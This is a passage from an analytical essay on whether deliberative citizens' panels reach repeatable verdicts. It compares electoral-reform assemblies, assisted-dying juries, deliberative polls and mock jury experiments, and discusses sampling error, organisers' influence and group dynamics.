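A series of forums outside Meta's programme avoids two of these difficulties. The Danish Board of Technology, a body that organises public participation in science policy, coordinated World Wide Views on Global Warming in 2009. About 4,000 people in 38 countries met in groups of roughly 100 on the same day. They read the same booklet, watched the same videos and voted on the same multiple-choice questions. A later round, on climate and energy, involved about 10,000 people in 76 countries in June 2015.

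Because the organisers published votes by country, anyone can compare dozens of panels that met on the same day and were asked questions with the same wording. Both rounds held more meetings than there were countries, so some countries had two or more panels on the same day. These are nearly parallel panels, and comparing them could show how much of the gap between countries would also appear between panels in the same country.

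Participants in the forums voted only after discussing, so the results show their opinions after discussion but not how much those opinions had changed. The national organisers also chose participants for variety in age, occupation and education instead of drawing a random sample, so the formulas for chance disagreement do not apply. If 90% of one country's panel and 70% of another's demand a climate deal, the difference might reflect the two publics or whom each organiser was able to reach. Agreement between countries is also hard to interpret, because people willing to spend a Saturday discussing the climate may be more alike across countries than the general publics are. In 2009 about nine in ten participants worldwide thought a deal at that year's Copenhagen summit was urgent. With support that high, panels in almost every country would have the same majority, even if the sampling were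 poor.

### Shifts against levels

Shifts varied less between countries than final levels did. Across the 11 samples that answered the question on positive impacts, the standard deviation was 3.7 points for shifts and 14.5 for final levels. Adding the average rise of seven points to a panel's starting level would usually predict its final level to within four or five points. Using another country's final level as the prediction would be much less accurate.

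The advantage disappears within a country, where each method predicts better in one of the two pairs. Adding India's 2024 shift to its 2025 starting level predicts a final level of 89.4%, seven points too high, while the 2024 final level alone is within a point of the actual result. For the United States, the shift method is off by 4.4 points and the earlier final level by 7.2.

In a larger test, the wearables forum put eight of its proposals to the same people twice, once about the present and once about a future in which AI glasses are common. Averaged over both countries, support for the two versions differed by 2.5 points after deliberation, but the shifts in support differed by 4.8 points. Some of that larger gap is expected because a shift contains the error of two surveys. The rest arises because support was less stable before deliberation, when the two versions were 4.5 points apart.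 For example, Indian support for letting the AI assistant decide how people use glasses in public fell by 12.4 points in the present-day version and rose by 3.3 in the future one. The shifts alone would suggest opposite results, but final support was nearly the same, at 50.0% and 48.8%.

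## What happens when different organisers put the same question to citizens?

The Meta forums varied in date, subject and country, but one team designed them all. Other organisers have put similar questions to citizens without trying to replicate anyone's work. They chose their own evidence, rules and options, so a disagreement between their panels has many possible causes. Agreement between their panels is more convincing than agreement between two juries run by one team, because it occurred despite those differences.

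### Electoral reform in Canada and the Netherlands

British Columbia, Ontario and Yukon all elected their legislators by first past the post, in which each district has one member and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Each set up a citizens' assembly with nearly the same task of deciding whether to keep that system or recommend another.

| | British Columbia (2004) | Ontario (2007) | Yukon (2024) |
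|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 160 | 103 | 38 |
| Duration | Eleven months | Eight months | Four weekends from May to September |
| Members who voted to keep first past the post | 11 of 153 | 16 | None recorded (consensus for change) |
| Recommended replacement | Single transferable vote | Mixed member proportional | Ranked vote |
| Final vote on the recommendation | 146 to 7 | 94 to 8 | Consensus |

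The British Columbia figures come from the BC Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004). For Ontario, the 16 votes for the existing system come from Rose's *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (2007), and the final count comes from FairVote's *Ontario Will Vote on Proportional Voting*. Elections Yukon's *Plebiscite* (2025) describes the Yukon assembly and its mandate.

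Of the three replacements, the single transferable vote (STV) and the mixed member proportional system (MMP) are forms of proportional representation, and Yukon's ranked vote is not. Under STV, each district elects several members and voters rank the candidates. If a voter's favourite has more votes than needed to win, or too few to stay in the race, officials transfer the vote to the voter's next choice. Under MMP, people vote once for a local candidate and once for a party, and members from party lists bring each party's share of seats closer to its share of the vote. Yukon's ranked vote keeps one member per district. Officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices until someone has a majority.

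All three assemblies therefore rejected the existing system, by margins that chance could not explain, but no two chose the same replacement.

British Columbia and Ontario are the most instructive pair because both assemblies developed detailed versions of STV and MMP and compared them. British Columbia's members preferred STV by 123 to 31. Ontario's members overwhelmingly chose MMP as the first alternative to develop, with STV second, and later chose MMP as their preferred system.

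Sampling error cannot explain this. With 154 voters in discussion groups of about 13, and the intraclass correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, the standard error is about five points. If British Columbia's public would have split evenly between the two systems after deliberating, the assembly's 80% would be six standard errors from the public's view. The difference must have come from something about the two provinces or from how the organisers ran the two assemblies.

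### How the mandate and the starting point shaped the choice

One possible explanation is the size of the legislature. British Columbia's assembly members had to work with 79 seats. Under the MMP model they rejected, 60% of legislators would have come from constituencies, according to a news release from the BC Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform (2004). That would have left about 47 local seats instead of 79, making the average constituency about two thirds larger.

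Ontario's members proposed enlarging the legislature to 129 seats, 70% of them local, according to *The Ballot* (Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, 2007). The number of local districts would have fallen from 103 to about 90, making the average district only about 14% larger. Both assemblies cared about local representation, but British Columbia would have lost much more of it under MMP.

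This explanation is plausible but unproven. STV also enlarges districts, although each elects several members, so the number of voters per member stays the same.

The assemblies also judged the systems by different criteria. British Columbia's members settled on three basic values: proportional results, local representation and voter choice. They reported widespread opposition to the power of political parties, and STV lets voters choose between candidates from the same party. In Ontario a committee of legislators drew up eight principles in advance, including "effective parties" and stable government, and the assembly added a ninth, simplicity and practicality. An assembly whose criteria include effective parties has less reason to object to a system in which parties choose the list candidates.

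Yukon's members had less time, which may have favoured a simple change. Rose reports that Ontario's members had to make 15 decisions to design MMP, compared with six for STV, and felt rushed even with a dozen weekends. A ranked ballot is simpler because it needs no new districts or party lists. It also suits the Yukon members' priorities, which differed from British Columbia's. In *Support for Implementing Ranked Balloting in Elections* (2026), a letter to the premier, members of the Yukon Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform stressed broad support for each winner, less vote-splitting and more civil campaigns, while British Columbia's members put proportionality first.

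The Dutch assembly of 2006, the Burgerforum, shows how much a country's existing electoral system matters. Amy Lang, who studied British Columbia's process, writes that the Netherlands modelled its forum closely on British Columbia's. But Dutch voters already elected their parliament by proportional representation from party lists. The forum's roughly 140 members recommended keeping that system while giving voters more say over which of a party's candidates won seats.

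The Dutch forum disagreed with the three Canadian assemblies on whether to change the voting system, but it supported proportional representation, as British Columbia and Ontario did and Yukon did not. Which panels agree therefore depends on which verdict is compared, and verdicts on change are hard to compare between places that start from different systems.

### Reasons to discount the agreement among the Canadian assemblies

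The three rejections of first past the post are not independent. Ontario's organisers used British Columbia's assembly as a template and spoke to its staff and members before starting. One academic, Jonathan Rose, directed the teaching in both Ontario and Yukon, according to Queen's University's *Electoral reform expert Jonathan Rose available for comment on Yukon plebiscite vote* (2025).

Self-selection could also have pushed all three assemblies in the same direction. In British Columbia, 23,034 letters produced 1,715 positive replies, or 7%. In Ontario, more than 120,000 letters produced 7,033, or about 6%. Rose suggests that people with no interest in changing the system may have ignored an invitation to examine it. Some members arrived opposed to reform, and not all of them left or changed their minds, since there were 16 votes for the existing system. But if satisfied voters ignored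 the invitation everywhere, each new assembly would have the same bias.

A small exercise in Ontario resembles a replication but has the same problem. Law students who did research for the assembly held their own one-day "mini-citizens' assembly" and also recommended MMP, according to YFile, York University's news service. The students were not a cross-section of the public, and they had worked on the same material for the same organisers. Their agreement shows that the material could lead another group to MMP, but not that the public would choose it.

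Rose also thinks Ontario's assembly worked well partly because members did not arrive with well-developed positions on electoral systems. He says nobody knows how an assembly would handle a subject on which opinions were entrenched, so these results may not generalise to such subjects. People with weak opinions are more easily persuaded by whatever the organisers present.

### Assisted dying

Assisted dying is closer to that kind of subject, since many people have a view on it before they are invited to discuss it. The table gives the outcomes of three panels that organisers in different jurisdictions ran within about three years of each other.

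| Panel | Question | Support for the principle | Who should qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey, 2021 (23 members) | Should assisted dying be permitted, and if so, under what circumstances? | 78% | Adult residents with a terminal illness or unbearable suffering |
| France, 2022–23 (184 members) | Does the framework for end-of-life care suit the situations people face, or should it change? | 76% | Members divided, including over access for minors |
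| England, 2024 (28 members voting) | Should the law change to permit assisted dying? | 71% | People with a terminal condition who have the capacity to decide |

Jersey's government commissioned the first panel, and the French prime minister requested the second, a national citizens' convention. The third was a jury run by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that examines ethical questions in medicine.

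The three levels of support are close. Jersey's 78% represents 18 of 23 jurors and England's 71% represents 20 of 28. With panels this small, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points, so a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. The panels also reached similar results despite being asked very different questions. Jersey and England asked directly about assisted dying, while the French question did not mention it, yet three quarters of the French members ended in favour.

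The juries differed more on who should be eligible. Jersey's jury would have let someone with unbearable suffering but no terminal illness qualify. The English jury was mainly concerned with people who were dying, so the same person might not have qualified under its verdict. That difference would matter to a legislator at least as much as the shared majority, because a bill has to define who is eligible.

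New Zealand's result differs from those in Jersey, France and England. *A Citizens' Jury on Euthanasia/Assisted Dying* (Walker et al., 2020) describes a jury of about 15 people that researchers convened in Dunedin and that ended divided. The jury did not reach the opposite verdict, and a group of that size can easily contain enough opponents to prevent agreement even where most of the public is in favour. But leaving this case out would make the panels look more consistent than they were.

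As with the juries on patient records, much of the agreement is probably because most people favour the same side. Opinion on who should qualify is more evenly divided among several options, so small differences in membership, evidence or wording can change which option gets the most support.

### Genetically modified food

The Danish Board of Technology popularised the consensus conference, another format for small panels. Lay members choose the questions they want answered, examine experts in public and write a joint report. Several countries have held these conferences on genetically modified food, so it is one of the subjects that organisers have most often put to citizens independently.

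In *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics*, Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues (2009) compare citizens' panels on the same question. They find that governing elites are often "Promethean", meaning confident that technology can solve the problems it creates. They conclude that the panels almost always took a more precautionary view than these elites, even though organisers had set them up in varied circumstances.

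Citizens do tend to be more cautious than officials, and this pattern is hard to attribute to one facilitator or one set of witnesses. But it is a weak form of agreement, because it compares citizens with officials and not with each other. If officials are at 8 on a scale from 0 (ban the technology) to 10 (no special rules), conferences that end at 3 and 6 are both more precautionary than the officials, yet they are further from each other than the second is from the officials. The baseline also varies between countries, since "more cautious than the government" describes a different position where the government is already cautious.

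Precaution is also a broad category. It includes both a demand for clear labels and a demand for a moratorium, just as one theme in the wind farm juries' principles included opposing positions on turbine numbers. The conferences are therefore good evidence that deliberating citizens tend to be wary of genetically modified food, but much weaker evidence of what they would want a government to do.

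### Who chooses the witnesses

In most of these comparisons, panels may disagree because of something an organiser decided, such as the witnesses, the rule for reaching a decision, or the wording and range of options.

Roberts and colleagues give the fullest account of witnesses. They interviewed those who appeared at the Scottish wind farm juries and examined nine other projects on energy and the environment. They rank five ways to choose witnesses, from the least desirable, in which the body commissioning the panel recommends them, to the most desirable, in which participants identify whom to approach. In practice, organisers or an oversight panel chose at least the first witnesses in every project.

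Organisers could then choose only from the people who were available. The wind farm organisers approached 25 people to secure seven witnesses. They took one of the seven from the stewarding board, the outside advisers overseeing the project, because they could find nobody else. Organisers of a project on electricity in New Brunswick approached 34 people and also ended with seven. No women gave evidence to the wind farm juries, and three of the projects that Roberts and colleagues reviewed had no female witnesses. If the organisers had held the juries a month later, different people might have been free and the jurors would have heard different evidence.

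Organisers also control less of the evidence than critics sometimes suppose. The wind farm organisers asked witnesses to submit their slides in advance, and none did. Jurors and other witnesses thought the supposedly neutral witness was biased. There was no screening for misleading claims, and several witnesses complained that their opponents had made them.

Letting jurors choose witnesses reduces the organisers' influence, but it can make verdicts less repeatable. In Australia, Infrastructure Victoria put its 30-year plan to two juries of 43, one in Melbourne and one in the regional city of Shepparton. The oversight panel picked the first day's witnesses and the jurors picked the rest. Melbourne's jury heard 17 witnesses and Shepparton's eight. If their verdicts had differed, nobody could have said whether the cause was the place, the people or the evidence. Roberts and colleagues also warn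 that jurors who know little about a subject may ask for witnesses who support what they already believe.

The evidence that panels hear probably affects their verdicts. Research that Roberts and colleagues cite attributes most of the opinion change in panels to the information stage. But their own study did not compare the verdicts of panels that heard different witnesses. The wind farm juries don't settle the question either, because the jury with two replacement witnesses finished close to one of the others.

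A proper test would recruit several juries from one population and randomly assign them to different lists of equally qualified witnesses. It would have to be large, because with two juries of 17 for each list, and the design effect of 1.8 used earlier for a jury that deliberates as a whole, a difference in support would have to be about 32 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. No such experiment appears to have been published.

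### Votes, joint statements and thresholds

The decision rule is easier to isolate, because researchers can change it while keeping everything else the same. In *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power*, Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010) asked small groups of Finns whether the country should build a sixth nuclear power plant. Some groups ended with a secret ballot, and others had to write a common statement.

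The design separates two effects that ordinary comparisons mix up. The rule might change what people think, because members who must write something together have a reason to look for common ground. Or it might change only what the group reports, because a ballot records how many people dissented and a common statement can conceal it. A questionnaire that every participant answers privately, whatever their group's rule, can detect the first effect. Comparing Yukon's consensus with British Columbia's 146 to 7 vote can't separate the two, because if seven Yukon members had private doubts, the official result would not show them.

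When panels do vote, a threshold can produce opposite verdicts from similar levels of support, as in the earlier example of a 70% rule. Under a 75% rule, the Jersey and French panels would have approved assisted dying and the English jury would have rejected it.

The order of votes matters as well. British Columbia's members first chose between STV and MMP, then decided whether to keep the existing system, and finally voted on recommending STV. Support for STV rose from 80% in the first vote to 95% in the last. At least some of the 31 people who had preferred MMP must have backed STV once it was the only alternative left. Ontario's 94 to 8 vote for MMP probably also included members who had first preferred another system. Comparing only the final votes would suggest that each province's members were almost unanimous about a system that the other's had turned down.

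### The wording and range of options

Two votes in Ontario's assembly show that the wording of a question can change how much opposition a panel appears to have. On 14 April 2007, 16 members said they preferred the existing system to the assembly's MMP model. The next day, only eight voted against sending MMP to a referendum. The members and the proposal were the same, but the second question was whether the public should decide, and at least eight members who preferred the existing system did not oppose that. A report that quoted the first vote as "opposition to MMP" would give twice the figure of one that quoted the second.

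The forum on chatbots had a comparable result. Adding the words "with the permission of the user" turned a split between countries into majorities in favour in all four. In both cases a few words changed what people were asked to accept, which is not the same as a change of opinion.

The range of options may have a larger effect, and it is harder to see because missing options never reach a vote. A critic in the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Electoral reform in Ontario fails to win enough votes* complained that the assembly began with "off-the-shelf" models. The critic argued that it should have collected ideas from the public first and then brought in experts to build a system around them, which might have produced something quite new. The assembly did partly do this, since some members of the public sent in their own systems and staff summarised them for the assembly. But a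 summary of an amateur's hybrid system is at a disadvantage against two systems that members had spent weekends studying.

Referendums on the assemblies' proposals have the same limit. In British Columbia, 57.3% voted for STV, just short of the 60% needed for it to take effect automatically. In Yukon, just over 56% voted for a ranked vote. Support for the two systems was almost equal, but each was offered as the only alternative to first past the post. The results therefore don't show which system people would have preferred from a longer list, so they can't show which assembly better judged what its public wanted.

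As with witnesses, there is no randomised evidence on how wording and options affect verdicts. An experiment could give one set of parallel panels three options and another set the same three plus a fourth, then test whether the fourth wins or changes the order of the rest. The cases above show that wording and options can change a verdict, but not how often or by how much.

### Do organisers determine the outcome?

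Sceptics conclude that if the organisers pick the question, the witnesses, the options and the rule, they may in effect pick the answer, and the panel only lends it legitimacy. Members of Ontario's assembly thought the staff were very important to its success. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the academic director 6.62 and the chair 6.61, close to the learning phase at 6.64.

Defenders reply that good practice limits this power. A stewarding board with members from opposing sides approves the witnesses and materials, and outsiders can check them once they are published. Organisers live-streamed two of the projects that Roberts and colleagues reviewed and released recordings of others. British Columbia's members also chose some of the advocates they heard, inviting people who had impressed them at public hearings. In Ontario, 93.3% of members rated the staff's presentation of the options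 as very or somewhat unbiased.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because members can notice a slanted presentation but can't easily notice an option or argument that nobody presented. A board can miss these omissions too if its members share an assumption. The 2007 Climate Change Citizens' Summit in England included no opposing argument, even though it heard from government, business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia. Publication helps critics find such gaps, but usually only after the panel has voted.

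Still, the strongest version of the sceptics' claim does not fit the record. Rose directed the teaching in both Ontario and Yukon, yet one assembly recommended proportional representation and the other recommended a non-proportional system. If Rose had decided the verdicts, they should have matched. Panels in Jersey, France and England all produced majorities for assisted dying, although their organisers, questions and national debates differed. Public opinion that leans strongly one way is a more likely explanation than a hidden preference shared by all three organisers.

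Organisers seem to influence a verdict most when members begin with weak opinions and choose among several technical options, as they did with voting systems, and least on a question of principle where most people already lean the same way. A commissioner who wants to know how much the organisers affect a verdict could hire two teams, give them the same question and budget, and keep them from consulting each other. That would cost about twice as much as one panel, but a second jury run by the same team could not test the organisers' influence.

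## Does group discussion make verdicts more or less repeatable?

Everyone on a panel receives the same briefing, but each discussion group has its own conversation. Those conversations can make panels agree with each other more often, by bringing the same arguments to everyone's attention, or less often, by turning small differences between groups into large ones.

Discussion can make verdicts more repeatable by letting members share what they know. Suppose 30% of people would think of an important objection by themselves. If two people decided alone, there would be a 42% chance that only one of them had thought of it. In a group of six, there would be an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) that at least one member thought of it and could tell the rest, so the chance that only one of two groups had the objection would be 21%. Members can also correct one another's mistakes. If pooling knowledge like this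 raised support for a proposal from 55% to 65% of the public, the chance that two juries of 17 reached the same majority verdict would rise from 55% to 82%.

But people also seek approval and avoid open disagreement. If the first speaker sounds confident and the next two agree, a fourth member with doubts may keep quiet, and the undecided may join what looks like the winning side. A second group with the same mix of opinions but a different first speaker could reach the opposite verdict.

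### What happens to 55% support if the majority always wins

If 55% of the public support a proposal, a random group of nine will have a majority in favour 62% of the time. If every group then ends up unanimous for whichever side had more members at the start, average support across many groups rises from 55% to 62%, even though nobody has learned anything. The result also becomes less certain, because each group now provides one independent answer instead of nine.

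The table applies three rules to a deliberative poll of 405 people in 45 groups of nine.

| How members reach their final opinion | Average final support | Standard error | Chance that two polls have the same majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 55% | 2.5 points | 96% |
| All adopt the group's initial majority | 62% | 7.2 points | 91% |
| All adopt the first speaker's opinion | 55% | 7.4 points | 63% |

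Following the majority reduces agreement less than following the first speaker does, because it moves average support further from 50%, which offsets part of the extra uncertainty. It harms comparisons of support levels much more. The 95% range for the gap between two polls is 7 points when members decide alone and would grow to 20 points if every group followed its majority.

When a citizens' jury deliberates as one group under the majority-wins rule, everyone adopts the initial majority's view, so discussion never changes which side wins. A jury of 17 that starts at 9 to 8 finishes at 17 to 0, and two such juries still agree 55% of the time. But two juries that start at 9 to 8 and 8 to 9 would now report unanimous and opposite verdicts. Readers would assume the juries deeply disagreed, although their initial votes differed by only one juror.

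### How far groups moved in 21 deliberative polls

Real discussion groups rarely become unanimous. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues measured how often groups in 21 deliberative polls moved in the ways that critics of deliberation fear. The polls covered subjects from the British monarchy to electricity supply in Texas, and 16 of the 21 met in person. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gives 2,601 group-issue pairs. Fishkin co-wrote the paper, so the results show the format as its designers run it.

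The study measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and tested for three changes. Homogenisation is a fall in the standard deviation of opinion within a group. Polarisation is a shift in the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale. Domination is a shift in that average towards the initial opinions of the group's more advantaged members.

| Change within a group | Share of group-issue pairs | Average size |
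|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.008 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Domination by those with higher incomes | 48.5% | 0.000 |

Homogenisation was the only effect that happened more often than its opposite, and all the averages are small. Two members of a typical group of 20 could lower its standard deviation by about 0.015 if each moved by a tenth of the scale. The negative figure for polarisation means that groups moved slightly towards the middle on average.

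These figures are small even though people changed their opinions. The average participant moved by 0.203, and the average group's mean moved by 0.092. Men and women moved towards each other's starting opinions, as did people with more and less education. In both cases the more advantaged side moved slightly further.

Luskin and colleagues conclude that deliberation need not distort opinion. That seems fair for the distortions they measured, but all three measures compare a group with its own starting point, so they do not show whether two groups would agree. Suppose two groups start at 0.60 on the same issue, and one finishes at 0.69 and the other at 0.51. The first has polarised and the second has moderated by the same amount, so average polarisation is zero, but the groups are now 0.18 apart.

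The homogenisation figure gives a rough limit on how far groups might have diverged. Luskin and colleagues describe a standard deviation of 0.245 as middling, and a fall of 0.013 from that level removes about 10% of the variance within groups. If opinion across the whole poll remained as varied as before, that 10% must now lie between groups. The intraclass correlation would then be about 0.10, twice the value assumed earlier, and a poll of 400 people in groups of 15 would be about as precise as a poll of 167 independent people. But if opinion across the whole poll also became about 10% less varied, the groups need not have diverged at all. So even a small average change within groups could affect repeatability, depending on how much variation across the whole poll changed.

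Members of a group tended to move together. If they had changed their minds independently and at random, with changes averaging 0.203, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the mean of a group of 15 would have moved by only about 0.05, but the actual figure was 0.092. Members may all have responded to the same briefing and experts, in which case a second panel should move the same way, or they may have followed one another, in which case it might not.

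If better-educated members had commonly dominated their groups, separate panels would have drifted in the same direction, towards those members' opinions. The panels would have agreed with each other more often but represented the public less well.

### Why totals can repeat when individual opinions do not

Individual answers are much less stable than averages. Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare participants' answers before and after the 2022 and 2023 Meta forums. A lower τ means more "opinion mixing", their term for a change in the order of participants.

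| Forum | Median τ, deliberators | Median τ, controls | Questions on which deliberators reordered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (32 countries) | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 of 71 |
| 2023 (4 countries) | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 of 44 |

On nearly every question and in both years, participants' order changed more after deliberation than it did among controls, who answered the survey twice without deliberating. This is good evidence that the effect repeats, but the effect is small. A τ of 0.248 means that two participants picked at random keep the same order on a typical question 62% of the time, compared with 65% for controls. Most of the reordering therefore comes from the ordinary instability of survey answers, and deliberation reorders two or three more pairs in every hundred.

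Overall support can stay the same even when many individuals change their minds. If 60 of 100 people support a proposal, and 15 supporters and 15 opponents switch sides, support is still 60%. The same thing happened on a small scale in one of the Manchester juries on patient records. Random individual changes cancel out more completely in larger groups. A commissioner who cares about the public's level of support can therefore tolerate many individual changes, provided people are not all changing their minds in response to the same person in the room.

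Deliberation had less predictable effects on how divided people were. In the control groups, the variance of opinion fell on nearly every question. Among deliberators, it rose on 39% of the questions in 2022 and on 9% in 2023, though the platform and method of moderation were the same.

The student poll with 116 discussion rooms shows how a room's opinions might diverge from those of other rooms. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate each statement as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2) a proposal. A room whose average rating was one point higher shifted 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the 0 to 10 opinion scale. Members who said nothing about the proposal also shifted, by 1.2 points. The link between talk and opinion was stronger in rooms where speakers backed their views with examples. The novelty of the arguments made no detectable difference. This counts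 against the idea that groups gain mainly by pooling information, but only weakly, because it is a null result from automated ratings.

The same analysis also found a tendency for rooms to converge. When two rooms voiced the same amount of support, a room that began one point more favourable than the other ended only about half a point more favourable. Part of this narrowing is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average when measured again. Together, the two estimates imply that rooms would move apart only if an extra point of initial support raised the average rating of what people said by more than about 0.29. The published estimates do not directly show whether it does.

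### Many mock juries, one case

Mock jury experiments come closest to running dozens of parallel panels, because researchers can give many groups the same evidence. But unlike citizens' juries, criminal juries must usually agree on a verdict.

The largest set of experiments concerned punitive damages, which American juries award to punish a defendant, on top of compensation for the victim. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. Each juror made a judgement alone before the jury deliberated. Juries' awards were systematically higher than the median amount their members had first chosen. Schkade and colleagues argue that this "severity shift" occurs because people find arguments for a larger award more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one.

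Such a shift would not by itself make juries harder to predict. If every jury doubled its middle member's figure, the ratio between any two juries' awards would stay the same. But Schkade and colleagues also found that deliberation made already erratic awards even more erratic. When people rated how severely the defendant should be punished on a fixed scale instead of in dollars, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Two juries hearing an outrageous case would both move up and might agree more closely than before, but juries hearing a middling case might start on either side of the scale's midpoint and move apart.

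Repeatability depends heavily on the scale a panel uses. *Punitive Damages*, a book based on more than 600 mock juries, reports that juries tended to agree in their moral judgements of a defendant's conduct, but their dollar awards were unpredictable. A dollar amount has no upper limit and no agreed meaning, so people who are equally angry can name very different sums. A citizens' panel's answers may well be less repeatable when it has to name a price, a tax rate or a number of turbines than when it judges whether something is a good idea.

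In a Scottish mock jury experiment, Ormston and colleagues varied the rules of deliberation. Participants watched a filmed trial for rape or assault and gave a private verdict before and after deliberating. As Curley, Munro and colleagues (2021), in *Informing reform*, summarise it, juries had either 12 or 15 members, could choose from two verdicts or three, and needed either a simple majority or unanimity. (Scots law had a third verdict, "not proven", which acquits.)

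Jurors who needed only a simple majority were more likely to favour a guilty verdict than jurors who needed unanimity, but the difference was significant only after deliberation. Since jurors gave these answers individually, the rule seems to have changed their own views as well as the verdict the jury reported. Members of 12-person juries took more part in the discussion, changed their minds more often and were less likely to favour guilty afterwards than members of 15-person juries.

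If 60% of people would convict after hearing the evidence, only about one in 460 juries of 12 would start with everyone in favour of conviction. When the verdict must be unanimous, the other juries can convict only if some jurors give way, and who gives way can depend on personality as much as on argument.

A smaller study in Troop and Lagnado's *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) shows how group verdicts can divide. Psychology students in London judged a captain and a mate who, starving in a lifeboat, had killed and eaten the ship's apprentice. The defence was duress of circumstances. Of the 114 students, 29 decided alone. The other 85 sat in 15 groups of four to six, and each group had to agree on a verdict before its members gave private ones.

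Discussion did not make guilty verdicts more common in Troop and Lagnado's study. In both conditions 72% said guilty: 21 of the 29 students who decided alone and 61 of the 85 group members. Troop and Lagnado had expected groups to convict more often because discussion would help them notice that the sailors could have drawn lots.

The groups behind that average were sharply divided. Given the number of students in each kind of group, 11 groups must have convicted and four acquitted. The last column of the table estimates what members would have said privately if they had not influenced one another. The estimate assumes groups of six, a 72% chance that each member favours guilty, and acquittal in a tie.

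| Group verdict | Groups | Members | Privately said guilty afterwards | Expected without influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 11 | 64 | 57 (89%) | 80% |
| Not guilty | 4 | 21 | 4 (19%) | 45% |

Private opinions therefore split along group lines far more than chance would produce. The students may have persuaded one another, or they may have wanted their private answers to match the verdict they had just signed. Troop and Lagnado could not tell which, partly because nobody recorded the discussions or collected group members' private verdicts beforehand.

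Two of the 15 six-person groups, picked at random, would have reached the same verdict 58% of the time after discussing the case for up to half an hour. Two of the students who decided alone would have agreed 59% of the time. The group figure is imprecise, since two more guilty verdicts would have raised it to 75%, but it doesn't suggest that discussion made verdicts on this case more repeatable.

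In an even smaller study, *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, Fawcett, Ball and colleagues (2025) gave four juries of two to four students a 20-page transcript of a murder trial and a replica of the victim's skull. Each jury had to reach a unanimous verdict. Two convicted and two acquitted.

Four juries are far too few to estimate a rate. Even if three in four such juries would convict, there is a 21% chance that two of the four would convict and two would acquit. Ten of the 13 students said during deliberation that they thought the defendant was guilty, including all three members of one jury that acquitted her. That verdict was consistent with their belief, because the law requires proof and not just belief. But part of the jury's doubt rested on a mistake. Two members thought that the model of the skull came from photographs, when the transcript described a scan of the body. No one on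 the jury corrected them, though another jury might have included someone who remembered the scan.

### The same jury, convened twice

Hu and colleagues found that online juries were as consistent as individuals across similar cases. They had expected early remarks to lead the same jury to different verdicts. To test this, they changed jurors' pseudonyms so that they could reconvene juries without the jurors realising it.

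Part of the explanation was group polarisation, meaning here that discussion strengthened the majority a jury began with. The same people tend to start with the same majority, so if discussion strengthens it, they will usually reach the same verdict. When Hu and colleagues combined members' opinions without discussion, consistency fell. One plausible reason is that one member changing their mind can reverse a 4 to 3 vote, but not a firm consensus formed through discussion.

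JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes the paper's conclusion that "society's trust in groups is well founded — but only when they deliberate." That is a reasonable reading of an experiment that compares each jury's verdict with its own earlier one, but it does not follow that a different jury would agree. If seven of ten juries hearing the same dispute always sided with the complainant and three always sided with the accused, each jury would be perfectly consistent, yet two juries picked at random would agree only 53% of the time.

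Because the experiment reconvenes the same jurors, it cannot show whether their verdict depends on who happened to be invited. By hardening the initial majority, discussion may even make the verdict depend more on who was invited, since a jury that starts with an unrepresentative majority becomes firmly committed to it.

### Private votes and required verdicts

Luskin and colleagues think deliberative polls probably show so little distortion partly because nobody has to agree and moderators discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion. When a group must reach a joint decision, its members have a reason to go along with whichever opinion is gaining ground. Luskin and colleagues call for experiments that vary such features one at a time. The Scottish results support their explanation, since changing only the number of jurors who had to agree changed private opinions.

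In the shipwreck case, 11 of the 85 group members privately disagreed with their own group's verdict. In the private votes, 72% of group members chose guilty, the same share as among students who decided alone. A single group could have reached either verdict.

That stability comes from combining the results of many groups, though, not from privacy itself. A citizens' jury that deliberates as a single group has no other results to combine, and a secret ballot at the end cannot undo the influence its members have already had on one another. A ballot after the verdict also doesn't show what people thought before they had to agree. To learn that, organisers need to ask jurors privately at least twice, once after the evidence and once after the discussion but before the group settles its answer.

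If 17 jurors split 9 to 8 in a private vote after hearing the evidence, a second jury could easily reach the opposite verdict. But if the same jurors then talk until they agree, and the organisers publish only the final verdict, the commissioner sees 17 to 0 and can't tell that the jury was closely divided.

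## Is disagreement between panels an error?

When two parallel panels reach opposite verdicts by a margin that chance cannot explain, one of them made an error only if there was a right verdict to reach. Political theorists disagree about what a panel is supposed to get right. Some think it estimates what an informed public would want, and others think it searches for the correct answer. A third group expects it only to clarify the reasons on each side.

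### Measuring one public's opinion

If Fishkin is right that a panel shows what an informed public would think, two panels from the same public should finish with levels of support that differ only by chance. Panels from different publics could disagree and both be accurate. In the 2023 forum, for example, the Brazilian and German panels finished 33 points apart on using people's online activity to personalise chats.

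This standard applies to levels of support, not to which side has a majority, so two panels that finish at 52% and 48% support can both meet it while giving a government opposite instructions.

### Finding the correct answer

Epistemic theories of democracy make a stronger claim, that some political questions have better and worse answers and that groups of citizens are good at finding the better ones. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that large, inclusive groups do this well partly because their members think about problems in different ways. An older argument is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

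In the theorem, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability p, greater than one half, of voting for the correct option. The votes are also independent, meaning that once we know which option is correct, learning how one member voted doesn't help us predict how another voted. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

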